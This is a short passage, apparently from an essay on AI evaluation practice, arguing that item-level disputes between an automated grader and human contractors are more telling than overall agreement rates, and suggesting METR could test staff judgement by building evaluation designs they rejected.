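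At that point, individual disagreements are more informative than the overall rate of agreement. An evaluator can take the items on which the automated grader and the contractors differ, collect the evidence for each grade, and have someone else check it. If the grader marks a calculation on page 12 as wrong, a contractor can redo the calculation, even if they would never have found the mistake themselves. An automated grader that was right in most of these disputes would be a suitable replacement for the contractors, despite its low agreement with them.

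A reviewer can't check some work in this way, such as a design for a new evaluation. METR could build a few of the designs that its staff rejected and a few that they liked, then see which ones separated strong models from weak ones. That would test the staff's judgement as well as the models', but it would take far more work than asking for an opinion.
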